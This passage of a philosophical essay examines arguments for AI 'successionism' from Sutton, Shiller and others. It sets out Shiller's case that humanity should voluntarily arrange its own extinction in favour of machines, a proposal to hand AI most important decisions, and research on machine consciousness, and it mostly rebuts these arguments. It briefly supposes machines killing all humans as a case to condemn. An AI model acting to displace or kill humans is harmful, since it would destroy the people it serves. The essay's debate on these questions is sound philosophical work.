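The last step is the least secure, because the cleverest people in a country seldom govern it. The step seems more plausible when we compare species, since chimpanzees now depend on human decisions for their survival. But chimpanzees still exist, so losing power isn't the same as going extinct. The first step may also be too weak to support the argument, because governments without a shared view of the world still agreed to protect the ozone layer.

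Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't give us a reason to welcome it. Death is inevitable too, and we don't usually celebrate it. Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, so he needs a separate reason to welcome it. He finds one by taking "the point of view of the universe", which began with dust, then produced stars and their planets, then life, and now designed things. Plants and animals can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but he thinks designed minds will be able to design other minds, and that we should be proud of starting this.

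The phrase is Sidgwick's, but he used it to say that one individual's good matters as much as another's. Sutton uses it to describe a sequence of events much like the jellyfish's, with one more stage at the end. Coming later in evolution, or outcompeting others, doesn't make something worth more. The contrast with design is also weak for now, because engineers train today's AI systems on huge amounts of data and don't fully understand the results. In this respect, the systems are rather like children.

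In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends that we embrace the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that this sort of message appeals to people because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and it is a relief to hear that our replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. This doesn't refute Sutton, since a comforting idea can still be true, but it does mean that we shouldn't treat the idea's popularity among AI researchers as evidence for it.

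Sutton told Patel that it is our choice whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that we would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis, however closely related to us they were. Sutton also said that change should be voluntary. An extinction that people didn't want would fail this test.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, doesn't rely on inevitability or on stages of the universe. He argues from what we owe to future generations:

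- We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness.
- We will find it fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
- If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of those who come after us much better, we should make it, even if different individuals would then exist.
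- The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would support better lives if we used them for machines, and we could make the change in relative comfort.

Therefore, once we can make such machines, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to them.

Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain to ourselves. Suppose one energy policy would lead to a population whose lives are worth 50 units each, and another to a population of different people whose lives are worth 90. Choosing the first looks wrong, although nobody in that population would be worse off, since they would otherwise not exist. Shiller says it is hard to explain why we must avoid lowering future well-being from 90 to 50 but needn't raise it from 50 to 90, when the choice is the same.

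He considers three objections. The first is that our imperfections give life depth. He replies that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that we could build the best amount into the machines. The second is that medicine could improve humans instead. He thinks it would be easier to start afresh, and that improved humans would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that machines could vary much more than we do, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

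Shiller concedes more in this last reply than he seems to realize. If a few communities of humans remain, humanity isn't extinct, and he has argued only for a smaller human population.

He also rules out force and suicide, and says people may have a right to have children if they choose. Extinction would then require nearly everyone to agree. If 99 per cent of people chose to raise machines instead of children, the remaining 1 per cent would be 80 million people, more than enough to continue the species.

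The argument about resources is also weaker than it looks, because Shiller's machines would need our share only if they couldn't leave the Earth. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving AI systems control over most important decisions, though not for human extinction. The systems would first have to be aligned, coherent, very intelligent, good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and proven on smaller decisions. One possible compromise would leave the solar system to humans and the rest of space to the machines. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so the machines would give up at most one hundred-billionth of them.

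### What counts as humanity

Some philosophers define humanity so that it could survive the death of every human being. Nick Bostrom has used the word for "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. The table shows whether humanity would survive the death of the last *Homo sapiens* under each definition.

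| What remains | *Homo sapiens* | Greaves and MacAskill | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intelligent life | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Intelligent machines that feel nothing | Extinct | Extinct, if moral status requires feeling | Survives, if machines count as life |
| Machines with minds and lives like ours | Extinct | Survives, if they count as our descendants | Survives, if machines count as life |
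| Octopuses that have evolved human-level intelligence | Extinct | Extinct | Survives |

The last row is odd because hardly anyone would say that humanity had survived as a race of octopuses. Bostrom can still call the second row a disaster, since he is also concerned with permanent and drastic losses of intelligent life's *potential*.

Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive while one hopes for the outcome that the other fears. But if machines killed everyone tomorrow, eight billion people would be dead whichever of the three definitions is used. It is clearer to say that *Homo sapiens* would be extinct and then ask how much of the loss its successors would make up for.

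### What a successor would need

According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI researchers to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. Whether a successor is worthy depends on which loss it has to make up for. For Sidgwick, happiness would be enough. Jonas would want beings who can take responsibility, and Frick would want beings who respond to moral reasons and enjoy art and science. For Scheffler, someone would have to carry on the things we value.

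On most of these views, intelligent machines would need to be conscious to make up for the loss of humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland with no children.

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça disagree, at least in part. They propose AI successors as insurance in case a pandemic or climate change kills us all, and they allow that these successors might not be conscious. Erler agrees in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that the idea is coherent. If we define beliefs, desires and memories by what they do, an unconscious machine could have yours. It might also acquire knowledge and complete difficult projects, which some philosophers think are good whether or not anyone experiences them.

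But Erler doubts that these things would be worth much without any conscious experience. Suppose you could live another 50 years, but only in a condition like sleepwalking. You would write superb novels without being aware of it, and no conscious being would ever read them. Few people would want those years, and a planet of such writers doesn't seem any better.

Consciousness isn't enough either, because conscious machines could be miserable. If a company made a trillion copies of a system that suffered whenever it had no work to do, an empty planet would be better. Happy machines might still do nothing worthwhile. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass. Sidgwick would not object to a galaxy full of contented grass-counters, but anyone who thinks that art, science and moral progress matter most would consider it a poor replacement for us.

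A critic in *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* objects to the idea that we could list everything valuable about human life and build machines that have more of it. In the critic's story, a stranger offers to replace a forest that a walker enjoys with plastic plants and drones that are greener, more varied and more musical. The stranger promises more of whatever the walker says he likes, but the walker can't list everything he likes about a forest. Listing what we value about love or happiness would be even harder. The critic also warns against using a scientific quantity instead of a list. For example, one mathematical measure of complexity ranks random noise highest.

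One commenter replied by describing a forest that does sound better than most, with real trees as tall as redwoods, natural handholds for climbing, and no mosquitoes. The story gives us good reason to distrust lists, but it doesn't rule out something better than us.

A successor would also have to last. *A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* argues that AI is more likely than humanity to stagnate or perish, because things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer. This rule is crude, and a new kind of mind might easily be an exception. But machines that depended on power stations and chip factories might break down within decades of our extinction, leaving very little in our place.

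A successor wouldn't need our culture to have worth, since an alien civilisation could be as valuable as ours without having heard of Shakespeare. But if part of the loss is that our music, friendships and unfinished science would not continue, only a successor that carried them on could make up for that part.

### Whether machines could be conscious

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from leading scientific theories. One indicator, central to global workspace theory, is whether a system shares information among many specialised parts. Another is whether it monitors its own perceptions. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators.

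Their approach assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so an ordinary digital computer wouldn't be conscious even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive.

Experiments haven't settled which theory is right even for humans. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory and a version of global workspace theory, using brain recordings from 256 people. Some predictions of each theory succeeded, but important predictions of both failed.

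We can't find out whether machines have feelings simply by asking them, because developers train them on text in which humans describe their own feelings. In a more careful test in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into a language model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The best models identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that a model can report on its own internal states, but a system could do that without feeling anything.

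Shiller's first premise is therefore an open question, and it may remain one even after someone builds a machine that behaves exactly as we do. He calls doubts about whether we could ever know "very reasonable", but says they don't affect the moral question. They do affect what we should do, however. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the machines are conscious, replacing ourselves with them carries the same chance of leaving nobody in the world.

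### Four cases

Suppose our successors either have long, happy and worthwhile lives or feel nothing at all. Suppose also that either humans freely stop having children or the machines kill them.

| | Successors with valuable lives | Successors that feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out by choice | No early deaths, and the successors may make up for much of the lost future | No early deaths, but the lost future is not made up for |
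| Machines kill all humans | Eight billion early deaths, but perhaps a good future | Eight billion early deaths, and no future of value except for animals |

Someone with an equivalence view would think neither case in the top row is bad, as long as the last generation didn't suffer. Someone with a further-loss view would think the top right case could be far worse than the top left. Both would condemn the bottom row, because however good the successors' lives were, they wouldn't help the people who died.

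Suppose the man who burned down a family's house out of spite then gives the land to a happier family of five, who would otherwise never have had a home. Any impartial assessment of what followed should count their happiness. But no court would accept it as a defence, because it doesn't bring the murdered children back.

Peter Singer has argued that some animals are replaceable, so that killing one painlessly could be made up for by creating another with an equally good life. He denied that persons are replaceable, because they have preferences about their own futures. He compared creating a preference to taking on a debt, which satisfying the preference only cancels. A new person's satisfied preferences therefore can't make up for the ones we thwarted by killing somebody else. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, argues that this debit view is untenable. It seems to imply that an excellent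 life with one disappointed wish makes the world slightly worse. But we can reject the view and still say that a person has a right not to be killed, and that making someone else happy doesn't compensate her for the loss of her life.

A consequentialist may not accept such rights, but even she can subtract from the loss only the part of the machines' value that wouldn't have existed if we had survived. Suppose that a human future would be worth 100 units and a machine future 300, and that sharing the galaxy with us would reduce the value of the machines' future by 1 unit. The total would be 399 if both survived and 300 if only the machines did. Our extinction would then mean a loss of 99 units, even though the machines' future would be worth three times as much as ours.

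Successors with valuable lives could still help a defender of Premise 4. If machines flourished after our extinction, as mammals and birds did after the end-Cretaceous extinction, the two aftermaths would be more alike. They would differ most if the machines felt nothing. But a defender can't also say that the machines would be worth more than we are because they have better minds. By that standard, humans are worth more than dinosaurs, and Premise 3 is false.

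### The best reply for replacement

An advocate of replacement can agree that killing people would be monstrous and still defend the top left case. Everyone alive today will die anyway, each generation already gives way to another, and our distant descendants will probably have values that we would find very strange. One commenter on the essay about successionism says he feels no more attached to a human civilisation 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, because he expects neither to share his present values. The advocate can argue that if strangers will inherit the Earth either way, it shouldn't matter whether they are biological.

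This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the survival of *Homo sapiens* matters in itself from the cosmic standpoint. If the machines were certain to have minds as rich as ours and happier lives, it would be hard to call the gradual, voluntary end of our species a cosmic evil, even if it saddened the last humans. But we can't be confident that machines would be conscious, as we can with human strangers.

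We could wait until we know more. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, a delay of 1,000 years would use up only a millionth of the time available. The advocate can answer that waiting is risky too. If the chance of some other disaster killing everyone were 1 per cent per century, we would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of dying out during those 1,000 years and leaving no successor. That is a good argument for building successors early, if we can do it safely, but not for dying out early, because we could build the machines and stay alive to find out whether they were conscious.
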